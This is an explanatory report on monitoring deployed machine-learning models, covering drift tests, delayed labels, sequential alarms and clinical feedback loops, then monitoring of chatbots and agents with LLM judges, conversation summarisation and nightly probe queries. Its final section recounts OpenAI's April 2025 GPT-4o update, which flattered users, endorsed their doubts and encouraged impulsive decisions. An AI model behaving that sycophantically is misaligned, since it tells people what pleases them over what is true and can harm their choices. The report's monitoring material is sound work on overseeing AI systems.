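*F(x)* is the share of patients whose value is at or below *x*, in the reference period (*q*) or the recent one (*p*). In the example, the share of patients under 60 fell from 50% to 40%, and the share under 80 fell from 80% to 70%, so *D* is at least 0.10.

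Whether this triggers an alarm depends on the number of patients. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm about one time in 20 when nothing has changed. Its threshold for *D* is about 1.36 × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of patients in the two periods. With 2,000 patients in each period, the threshold is 0.043, so the ageing that did not show up in the PSI triggers an alarm. With 100 in each, the threshold is 0.19, so a *D* of 0.10 does not trigger one.

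With very large samples, a statistical test can flag trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider a bank whose share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. If the true share were stable, a gap that large would have only a 0.15% probability, so the test rejects stability even though the change would not matter to a bank.

Both measures examine one variable at a time, and so can miss a change in how variables combine. High blood pressure might shift from mostly older patients to mostly younger ones while the total numbers of older patients and of patients with high blood pressure stay the same. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares patients across all their variables together:

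*MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(x) in the reference − mean of φ(x) in the recent window ‖²*

The function φ turns each patient's readings into a longer list of numbers that reflects combinations of those readings. The bars denote the distance between the two average lists.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show how to judge whether such a distance is large. They pooled 200 reference images and 200 recent ones, then 999 times shuffled the pool into two groups of 200 and recomputed the distance. If *b* of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (1 + *b*) / 1,000, and a value below 0.05 raises an alarm. Dolin and colleagues caution that tests on many variables together can have low power, meaning they often miss real changes unless the samples are large.

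### Testing many variables at once

If the invented hospital tests 20 stable inputs every week at the 5% level, it will get one false alarm a week on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the hospital would test each input at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given week to 5% at most. The hospital could still have false alarms in two or three weeks a year, and real changes become harder to detect. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false as the tests accumulate.

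False alarms can be frequent when each day's batch of cases is small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a 14-variable dataset about people's incomes, drawing every day's cases from the same population so that any alarm was false. With a PSI threshold of 0.2, batches of 50 cases a day set off an alarm on all 30 days, batches of 150 on about 12 days, and batches of 200 on fewer than two.

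Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms for other tests, but the detailed counts are the same with and without it, and the corrected threshold contains an arithmetic error. The PSI result is more believable because it fits how the index behaves in small samples.

### Changes that no input test can see

In the invented hospital, the model flags 400 patients a month and catches 80 of the 100 who deteriorate. Then a new treatment protects some patients whose readings look alarming, while a new infection strikes some whose readings look normal. The distribution of readings stays the same, so the model still flags 400 patients a month, but it now catches only 60 of the 100 who deteriorate.

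Recall has fallen from 80% to 60%, and precision from 20% to 15%. Yet the PSI is zero for every input, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and the MMD are also zero. Monitoring the model's outputs does not help, because the same inputs produce the same outputs. The total number of deteriorations is also still 100. The hospital can discover the problem only by matching alerts to outcomes.

Input tests also cannot detect changes in anything the hospital doesn't record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* discusses systems that screen photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Such a system may end up being used mainly on a group of patients for whom it works less well, or in clinics where poorer cameras make it work less well. Tracking patients' characteristics could reveal the shift, but often nobody has measured the relevant ones.

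### Drift without visible harm

A drift alarm can also sound when accuracy seems unchanged. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They used a model trained to detect 14 kinds of abnormality. Moving through the start of the pandemic, they repeatedly compared 500 earlier images with 500 later ones, applying the MMD to a compressed version of each image together with the model's outputs. The detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUC barely changed.

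The model may have coped well with the new patients. But an average over 14 abnormalities can hide a loss in one of them, and in further experiments the scores for single abnormalities changed more than the averages. The correct answers also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and the pandemic could have affected that software too. The study therefore shows drift without a visible loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the drift was harmless.

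In those further experiments, the team created drift artificially by replacing some of the later images. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector detected the change when images of patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but images of patients aged 65 and over had to replace 30%. The team could not explain the difference. With the same number of images, it also detected the change when images of men replaced 40% of the sample, but with only 500 images it missed replacements with men at every percentage the team tried. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

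Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should track drift even when they also check accuracy, because drift can make the accuracy check misleading. Suppose a model's alerts are wrong for 10% of men and 20% of women, and reviewers check alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month because that was once the mix of patients with alerts. They will find 11 errors in 100 alerts. If women come to make up 90% of those patients, the true error rate rises to 19%, but reviewers who keep the old sample will still find 11%.

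### Drift that did harm

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for changes in data that made a model worse. They studied the records of 143,049 patients on the general wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and built a model that used 91 inputs to predict death within two weeks. Their detector did not need to know which patients had died, because it applied the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs. They ran it on a moving 14-day window to find when a change had occurred.

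The detector found shifts between younger and older patients, in patients arriving from nursing homes or other hospitals, and when a model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not the reverse. It also found shifts when one hospital changed how many BNP tests, which doctors use to look for heart failure, and D-dimer tests, which they use to look for clots, it ran. It found no shift between the sexes, or when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage. It found none for the pandemic as a whole either, but with the 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A longer window would have diluted that month's data with data from calmer months.

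Several of these shifts came with large drops in performance for particular groups. After the changes in blood tests, the model's AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The BNP change also lowered AUC by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The move from community to academic hospitals lowered AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but raised it by 0.07 for younger patients.

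This is good evidence that a detector working without outcomes can find changes that matter. But the team used old records and mostly tested changes it already knew about, so the study provides little evidence of how many needless alarms a hospital would face. The team also reports that retraining the model after drift alarms raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the original model's AUC would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower, close to guessing.

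### How well alarms track harm

Badea and colleagues tested whether drift alarms respond to harm. They took two public models that read chest X-rays and altered the models' internal representation of each image in six ways that left every output unchanged. A detector monitoring the representation raised an alarm all six times, while one monitoring the outputs raised none. They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The representation detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output detector in 52%.

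The representation detector's readings were no better at predicting how much the Brier score would worsen than assuming the average loss. Measures based on the outputs did better. However, a measure based on the representation was best at predicting losses in AUC, so the best choice depends on which kind of harm concerns a hospital most. Both models performed below the quality level the team had set in advance, but two better models gave the same result on changes that did not affect the outputs.

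The problem extends beyond medicine. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes input drift as only weakly linked to actual loss of performance, though many teams rely on it while they wait for labels. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested monitors on models that estimate the state of a radio channel. An input detector raised an alarm in 38% of the windows where errors had grown by at least half and in 31% of those where errors had grown by a fifth or less. A monitor that estimated the errors directly raised an alarm in 82% and 9% of these windows, respectively.

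Some newer detectors are designed to ignore drift that does not reduce a model's accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between predictive models as the warning sign. The paper reports few false alarms from harmless drift, including in tests on a large set of hospital data.

Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay experts for a fresh set of correct answers. That could save a hospital a good deal of money, but only if the alarm sounds when accuracy falls. Waiting for an alarm from a detector like the one in the radio tests would have left 62% of the harmful windows unchecked. A hospital that uses drift alarms therefore also needs to check accuracy on a fixed schedule.

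## Measuring accuracy when correct answers arrive late, or never

Accuracy checks need labels, and many organisations can't get them in time. How long they wait depends on what the model predicts. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of predicting death within six months. If a model that does this gets worse in January, the hospital can't fully check January's predictions until July, whatever statistics it uses.

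Other labels are expensive to get. A hospital's records show who went to intensive care, but not which X-rays contained a small fracture that everyone missed. To find those, the hospital has to pay somebody to reread the images.

Some labels never exist because the decision the model informs prevents them. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, describe an example from Amsterdam UMC, a Dutch university hospital. Their model predicts whether a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive, so that doctors can skip the test for patients at low risk. If doctors follow its advice, those patients have no culture, and the hospital never gets the results that would show when the advice was wrong.

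### Why checking the alerts is not enough

Staff learn most about the cases a system flags, because those are the ones they follow up. In the invented hospital, the model flags 400 of 2,000 patients a month and catches 80 of the 100 who deteriorate. Suppose the hospital's records did not show who had deteriorated, and a doctor had to read each patient's notes to find out. Reading the notes of all 400 flagged patients would give the doctor the model's exact precision (80 out of 400, or 20%). But recall also depends on how many of the other 1,600 patients deteriorated, which those notes don't show. Recall would be 100% if none of them did, and 50% if 80 did.

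The doctor therefore has to check some unflagged patients too, chosen at random. Only 20 in 1,600 unflagged patients deteriorate, so a small sample gives a poor estimate. Checking a sample of 160, or one in ten, takes the doctor nearly 27 hours at ten minutes a patient, and the estimate is still rough. The sample contains two missed patients on average, and the hospital multiplies the number it finds by ten to estimate the total. In about one month in eight, the sample contains none, and the estimated recall is 100%. About as often, it contains four or more, and the estimated recall is 67% or less.

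Sampling more heavily from patients with high scores helps somewhat. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 200 unflagged patients with the highest scores. If the doctor reviews 80 of those 200 and 80 of the other 1,400, and the hospital weights the results by group size, the typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from 13 to 10. Most of the remaining error comes from the five misses with low scores, which a sampling plan based on those scores won't easily find.

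### How long a fall in recall can go unnoticed

Even with prompt and complete labels, recall varies by chance from month to month. The hospital needs an alarm threshold, the value at which someone must investigate. If *n* patients deteriorate and the model catches each one with probability *r*, the chance that it catches *c* or fewer is:

*P(K ≤ c) = Σ C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to c*

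Here *K* is the number caught, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* patients out of *n*. The table applies the formula to a fall in recall from 80% to 70%.

| Labelled events a month | Alarm if the model catches | Monthly chance of a false alarm (recall still 80%) | Monthly chance of an alarm (recall 70%) | Average months to an alarm | Months for a 90% chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
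| 100 | 72 or fewer | 3.4% | 70.4% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3.2% | 22.8% | 4.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 15.0% | 6.7 | 15 |

The average wait is 1 divided by the monthly chance of an alarm. Any delay in getting the labels comes on top of it.

The middle row fits both a small hospital and a large one that labels only a fifth of its deteriorations, but the delay harms more people at the large one. At 70% recall, the invented hospital's model misses ten more patients a month than before. By the time the monitoring alarm sounds, about 14 additional patients have deteriorated without an alert if the hospital labels every deterioration, or about 44 if it labels one in five.

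The bottom row could describe a subgroup, since a hospital with 100 deteriorations a month might have only ten among patients with kidney disease. A ten-point fall in recall for those patients would go unnoticed for almost seven months on average. Only a much larger fall would show up quickly. If their recall fell to 50%, the alarm would sound in 62% of months. *P-WIN deployment* reports this problem in a 90-day silent run of a model that predicts critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. Some demographic groups had so few events that tests for fairness between groups had little statistical power. The model's precision was also only 4%, or about 25 alerts for every correct one.

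The table's figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the original 80% is exact. If the hospital had measured it on 100 deteriorations, the true figure could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. Smaller declines are also much harder to detect. With 100 events a month, a fall from 80% to 75% sets off the alarm in only 28% of months.

### Checking every month without constant false alarms

The hospital runs a 3.4% risk of a false alarm every month, so its chance of at least one false alarm over a year is 1 − 0.966¹², or 34%. If it checked weekly with the same error rate, that chance would be about 83%.

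Separate monthly tests also waste evidence, because each one ignores the months before it. Suppose recall falls to 70% at the hospital with 20 labelled events a month. Five monthly tests would have a 73% chance of raising at least one alarm, but if recall had not fallen, they would have a 15% chance of raising a false one. If the hospital instead tests all 100 events together after five months, its chance of detecting the fall is almost as good (70%) and its risk of a false alarm is only 3%, but it gets no results until then.

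A sequential test lets the hospital check the results as often as it likes as evidence accumulates. The hospital keeps a running score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.875 (0.70/0.80) each time the model catches a deterioration and by 1.5 (0.30/0.20) each time the model misses one. Each factor is the probability of that result if recall is 70%, divided by its probability if recall is 80%.

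If recall is still 80%, the average factor is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and never bets more than they have has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. So if the hospital raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the model, even if somebody checks the score every hour.

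If recall is 70% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 110 labelled events on average, which takes a little over a month at 100 events a month and about 11 months at ten. A serious weakness of the simple version is that the score keeps shrinking while the model works well. After a good year, the invented hospital's score would take most of another year to climb back. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart fixes this by never letting the score drop below its starting value. The hospital gives up the lifetime guarantee and instead chooses how often, on average, it will accept a false alarm. With 20 events a month and the same rate of false alarms as in the table, a CUSUM chart would detect the fall to 70% in roughly 3.6 months instead of 4.4, which is useful but doesn't make up for a shortage of labels.

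Dolin and colleagues want tests with stated error rates of this kind to become standard for medical AI, in place of the manual and occasional checks they see as current practice. They propose that a hospital decide in advance how large a loss of performance it can tolerate, written τ, and then test two hypotheses against each other:

*H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ (the loss is tolerable)*

*H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ (the loss is too large)*

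*M₀* is performance before deployment and *M₁* is performance now. In this scheme, the hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen, then looks for the patients most affected and collects new labels from them.

The more recall a hospital is willing to lose, the longer it takes to detect a larger loss. If the invented hospital would accept a loss of five points, it must keep false alarms rare even when recall is 75%. With 100 events, it must therefore lower its alarm threshold from 72 catches to 66. If recall falls to 70%, the monthly chance of an alarm is 22% instead of 70%, and the average wait for one is 4.5 months.

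The proposal is good because it makes a hospital write down what would count as failure before it sees any results. But a statistically valid test can still be nearly useless. With ten events a month, the test stays within its stated false-alarm rate but misses a ten-point fall in recall in 85% of months. Dolin and colleagues list late, expensive or unavailable labels as a common and open problem, and they do not report a hospital running the whole scheme. Starting with a test for changed data is also risky if that test only examines inputs, because it would miss concept drift.

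### A model that held steady for a year

Some models keep working, as the Amsterdam blood culture model did when Schinkel and colleagues followed it through 3,035 emergency visits between October 2021 and September 2022. The model ran in the background, and doctors could not see its predictions. Each month the team compared the predictions with the culture results and plotted the scores on control charts, which show whether a value falls outside the range expected from ordinary variation.

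The year was a reasonable test because the hospital kept changing its COVID-19 rules and treatments. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, which was absent from the model's training data, and the share of patients admitted to the hospital fell outside its expected range. Cultures were positive in 13.4% of visits, compared with 11.5% in the training data. Yet every performance measure stayed within its expected range. The average AUC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier tests, and the team saw no need to adjust the model.

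The monthly AUC varied from 0.68 to 0.86, much the same spread as an unchanging model would produce over twelve months. There were only about 34 positive cultures a month, so chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.05. This variation also makes real declines hard to detect. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, the chart would raise an alarm only if the AUC dropped to about 0.63 in a single month, which is as low as the Michigan team's figure for Epic's first sepsis model. If the true AUC had fallen to 0.70, the chart would have raised an alarm in only about one month in ten.

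The team also tracked the Brier score, partly as a stand-in for calibration, which averaged 0.10. Forecasting 13.4% for every patient would have scored 0.116, so a bad model could score almost as well as a good one. The average over the whole year is still good evidence that the model had not become much worse, but weaker evidence that a hospital could rely on these charts to catch a decline within a few months.

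Calibration should be checked separately. Chi and colleagues (2022), included in El Arab and colleagues' July 2026 review, studied prediction models for cancer and found that calibration could worsen while the models' ranking of patients stayed relatively stable. They linked the decline to changes in how common the outcome was, in the mix of patients, and in how patients' characteristics related to the outcome.

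### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

When labels are missing, a team can try to estimate accuracy from old cases with known answers, giving more weight to those that resemble current patients. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes this method, called importance weighting. The example of the ageing hospital population used a simple form of it, weighting the model's recall in each age band by that band's new share of patients.

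Another way uses the model's predicted risks. If these are well calibrated, their sum is the number of deteriorations to expect, so:

*estimated recall = sum of the risks of flagged patients ÷ sum of the risks of all patients*

In the invented hospital, the 400 flagged patients have an average risk of 20%, which implies 80 deteriorations. The other 1,600 have an average risk of 1.25%, which implies 20. The hospital can therefore estimate on the same day that 80 out of 100 deteriorations, or 80%, will be among the flagged patients.

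The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the risks used to calculate it. If the true risk among unflagged patients is 2.5% rather than 1.25%, the model misses 40 patients instead of 20 and its real recall is 67%, but the estimate is still 80%. Low risks are especially hard to estimate accurately because so few low-risk patients deteriorate.

Both methods usually assume that only the mix of patients has changed and that a patient with given readings still has the same risk as before. They therefore miss concept drift. At the invented hospital, the estimate would have stayed at 80% when the new treatment and the new infection cut real recall to 60%. A better formula can't solve this problem. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that nobody can identify a change in the relation between inputs and answers without labels,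 and that estimating the loss of performance is infeasible without added assumptions.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested how well several of these methods estimate the performance of image classifiers when only the inputs change. They used two collections of everyday pictures, each with 95 kinds of artificial damage, and photographs of skin lesions from seven institutions that had supplied no training data. For each of these 197 changes, they compared estimated performance with actual performance.

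One of the methods they tested sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it matches the model's accuracy on those cases. If the model was right on 90% of the old cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of them exceeded. If only 84% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. Such methods usually apply one correction to every kind of case. Models tend to be overconfident about common categories and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can make the overall estimate right while leaving the estimates for rare categories badly wrong. Li and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each category.

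| What the methods estimated | Average error with one correction | Average error with a correction for each category |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Recall | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Precision | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |
| AUC (on a scale of 100) | 9.2 points | 6.0 points |

The separate corrections helped on every measure, but the errors for recall and precision remained large. A hospital trying to detect a fall in recall from 80% to 70% would be relying on an estimate that is typically off by 15 points.

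The methods would probably perform better in a hospital than those averages suggest. The averages cover several methods, and the best one estimated accuracy to within 2.9 points. Li and colleagues got the best results by combining methods. One picture collection has 100 categories, many of them rare in training, while the hospital's model only has to distinguish two outcomes. A constant monthly error would also matter less, because the hospital could watch for changes in the estimate. Even so, the results don't justify trusting a recall estimate that nobody has checked against labels.

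Other recent methods address a narrower question. The detector from Nguyen and colleagues uses disagreement between models and is designed to detect only whether performance has deteriorated, not by how much. It does not need the training data once monitoring begins, which helps a hospital whose vendor won't share that data. Its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and its detection rate varied noticeably between repeated runs, so it needs careful tuning beforehand.

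*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) deals with gradual change. Its method starts from the original labelled cases and matches each new batch of unlabelled cases to the batch before, which carries the old answers forward. It also measures the uncertainty of the resulting estimate and requests human labels where that uncertainty is high. This seems the most sensible use of such estimates. A hospital that can pay for 50 expert reviews a month learns more from them if it knows which cases are most in doubt, provided it keeps some reviews for a random sample, since the method could report low uncertainty where its estimates are wrong.

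### When treatment changes the answer

A label that arrives on time can still be misleading, because the model may have changed the outcome. Suppose staff in the hypothetical hospital treat patients after an alert, and treatment prevents half of the 80 deteriorations that the model catches.

| | No effective treatment | Treatment prevents half of the caught deteriorations |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 400 |
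| Deteriorations after an alert | 80 | 40 |
| Deteriorations with no alert | 20 | 20 |
| All deteriorations in the records | 100 | 60 |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent precision | 20% | 10% |

The model is as good as before, and 40 patients a month are better off, but its recorded recall has fallen by 13 points and its recorded precision has halved. If recall were really 80%, the model would catch 40 or fewer of 60 cases only about 1% of the time, so a well-designed statistical test would probably raise an alarm. More data would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion that the model has got worse.

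The same problem affects calibration. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and the steroid hydrocortisone, and the pressure never falls. Anyone who later compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates risk.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how this kind of feedback affects monitoring. According to El Arab and colleagues' summary, the feedback could make a successful model appear to get worse, and monitoring that accounted for it could avoid harmful decisions to retrain the model.

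Retraining is harmful here because the new records include patients with dangerous readings who stayed well only because staff treated them. A model trained on those records will give similar patients lower scores, and some will no longer trigger the alert that would have led to treatment. HealthDay reported on simulations of this effect in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After the researchers retrained the model once and kept its recall at 90%, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. Specificity fell by between 8% and 15% for a mortality model built after a kidney injury model was already in use. Two models in use at once also reduced each other's effective accuracy, by between 1% and 28%. So a hospital could make one model less accurate by acting on another's alerts, even if it never retrained either. The size of the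 effect in a real hospital would depend on how often staff act on alerts and how well the treatment works.

Feedback can also hide harm. Suppose a model flags 50 patients as likely to die even with intensive care, when 25 of them would die with it. Doctors trust the model and withhold intensive care from all 50 patients, and 40 die. The model's precision appears to be 80% rather than 50%, but 15 of the 40 would have lived with intensive care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives the exact conditions under which a model can do this kind of harm and still rank patients well after deployment. It also finds that a worse ranking after deployment may be a sign that the model is helping. So a hospital can't tell from recall and precision alone whether a model is helping its patients.

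Measuring the model only on untreated patients avoids outcomes that treatment has changed, but *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* warns that this can increase false alarms. One reason is that untreated patients are mostly those the model rated low-risk. Another is that clinicians' trust in the model changes over time.

In the invented hospital, the effect can be large even though the model stays the same. If staff treat a random half of the flagged patients, the untreated patients include 40 whose deterioration the model caught and 20 whose deterioration it missed, so measured recall is 67%. If staff come to trust the model more and treat three-quarters of the flagged patients, the untreated group includes 20 of each, and measured recall falls to 50%. If they treat everyone flagged, it falls to zero.

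The hospital can correct for this by giving extra weight to untreated patients who closely resemble treated ones. This requires a log of which patients staff treated and the facts that led them to do so. The correction still fails if staff treat every patient of a certain kind, because there are no similar untreated patients to give weight to.

Withholding alerts for a random tenth of patients would give the cleanest labels. About ten patients a month would then deteriorate without any influence from the model. At ten events a month, detecting a ten-point fall in recall takes 6.7 months on average (see the table of waiting times). During that time, the hospital would withhold correct alerts for about eight patients a month, about four of whom treatment would have kept from deteriorating.

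## Monitoring chatbots and agents

The invented hospital can check its deterioration model's predictions against what happens to each patient. Suppose it also buys a chatbot that answers patients' messages and drafts discharge summaries. Two good doctors would summarise the same hospital stay differently, so there is no single correct text to compare a draft with. Reviewers have to grade it against several written criteria instead. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, a paper mostly by Google staff, grade health answers separately for accuracy, safety and usefulness. An accurate answer can still be dangerous if it gives precise details that help someone harm themselves, and a safe and accurate answer is useless to a patient who can't follow it.

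The chatbot also has far more uses than anyone can test, because a patient can ask it about anything, whereas a model that looks for lung cancer on scans has one task. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that many uses of such systems are unforeseen during development. Use also changes as people learn what a system can do and phrase their requests differently. For this reason, Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own.

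The developer can change the chatbot without the hospital doing anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it put the model into ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI did not announce the last of these in advance, and later admitted that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

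Agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. An early mistake can also spoil later steps that look reasonable on their own. If an agent opens the wrong patient's record at step 3 and then summarizes it well, a reviewer who sees only the summary will find nothing wrong.

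### From a sample of conversations to a rate

The hospital can't pay people to read every conversation, so it starts with a random sample. As with patients' notes, it can add conversations on risky topics if it weights the results. For an agent, it should sample whole tasks, including each action and what each tool returned.

Software then screens the sample. A classifier is a model trained to recognise one kind of content, such as talk of suicide, and is often cheap enough to run on every conversation. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another system's output against written instructions, for example by checking whether a discharge summary leaves out an allergy listed in the patient's notes. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family than the system it grades. A judge from the same family could easily have the same blind spots.

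People then read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations to check how often the judge is wrong. Their verdicts are an imperfect standard, since experts also disagree with one another.

The judge's errors can badly distort the rate. The flagged share includes real faults, which depend on the judge's recall, and false flags, which depend on its specificity (the share of good conversations that it leaves alone):

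*flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)*

Solving for the true share gives:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)*

Suppose the judge flags 3% of conversations and has 80% recall and 98% specificity. The true share of conversations that should be flagged is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3%, and only about a third of the flags are correct. The table shows how much these results depend on specificity.

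| Judge's specificity | Estimated true share of bad conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5% | 68% |
| 98% | 1.3% | 34% |
| 97% | 0% | 0% |

At 97%, false flags alone account for the full 3%.

The hospital would need to know the specificity very precisely to use this formula. If people check 500 good conversations and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten, the estimated specificity is 98%, but the true value could plausibly be between about 96% and 99%. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to 2.6%. Estimating the specificity to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 19,000 good conversations.

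Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work. The judge flags 3,000 out of 100,000 conversations. If people read a random 300 of those and find that a third were bad, the hospital can estimate that about 1,000 of the flagged conversations were bad, give or take 160. It still has to find the bad conversations that the judge missed. About 250 of the 97,000 unflagged conversations are bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three.

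Trends in the flagged share can be as misleading as single figures. If the true share of bad conversations doubles from 1.3% to 2.6%, the flagged share rises from 3% to 4%. It rises by the same amount if the true share stays at 1.3% but the judge's specificity falls from 98% to 97%. A hospital that switches to a new judge could therefore see more flags even though conversations have not got worse. It can check for this by running the old and new judges on the same stored conversations before it compares one month with the next.

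Very rare faults are even harder to measure. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% involved requests that broke its election rules. That is roughly five conversations, if each one counted equally. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000 would have added 25 more. Even if the count of five were perfect, the true rate could be as low as 0.0006% or as high as 0.005%. The figure is good evidence that such requests are very rare, but a similar sample the following week could not reliably show whether they had doubled.

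### Summarising conversations without reading them

Judges find the faults that somebody has thought to look for. To discover unexpected uses, a company needs an overview of what people are asking, and it needs one without having its staff read private conversations. Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") for this purpose, and described it in *Clio* (2024). *CLIOPATRA* (2026) sets out how it works:

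1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. A model summarises each remaining cluster, and another grades the summary for privacy from 1 (it contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (it contains only general details).

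With such a tool, the invented hospital might discover that 60 patients had asked the chatbot whether to stop taking blood thinners before surgery, a use that nobody had tested. But if only 20 had asked, the system could drop the cluster of questions to protect their privacy, and the hospital wouldn't learn about them. A summary of requests also doesn't show whether the answers were good, so a judge or a doctor would have to check that separately.

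The privacy protections also have limits. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages if those stages fail in the same way, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone. Anthropic regularly audits the protections to address these risks. *CLIOPATRA* challenges the protections by studying how to extract private information from such summaries.

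Anthropic's current tool for this kind of analysis, Anthropic Insights, produced the election figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies for the tool. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analyzed it. Outsiders could choose the questions, which is better than reading only what a company decides to publish, but they still had to trust Anthropic's data collection.

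### Asking the live service the same questions

The hospital can also test the chatbot regularly with requests for which it already knows what a good answer should contain. It might keep 200 invented patient records, ask for a discharge summary of each one every night, and check that every summary includes the patient's allergies. It should send these requests through the same route as real ones, because a test on a separate copy of the model would miss a fault in the live service.

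Because answers vary, the hospital also needs an alarm threshold here. Suppose 5% of the summaries normally fail. If the hospital investigates whenever 19 or more of the 200 fail on a given night, chance will trigger about two false alarms a year. If an unannounced update doubles the failure rate to 10%, the alarm will sound on about 63% of nights, so the hospital will probably find out within two or three days. This is far quicker than waiting for patient outcomes because the correct answers are ready in advance.

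The method can find only the faults that its questions test for. The questions can also lose their value if they end up in the developer's training data, a risk that Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues raise for all fixed tests, so the hospital should keep them private. Even good questions may miss faults that appear only in long conversations or for some users, as happened twice at Anthropic.

### OpenAI's flattering update

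OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before launch, the new version had generally done well on prepared test questions. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

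OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days from the start of the rollout. OpenAI does not explain how much it learned from its own measurements and how much from complaints.

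This was much faster than the month or more that the hypothetical hospital would need to detect a ten-point fall in recall, partly because so many people used the product. But with that many users, a fault lasting a few days could reach hundreds of millions of people.

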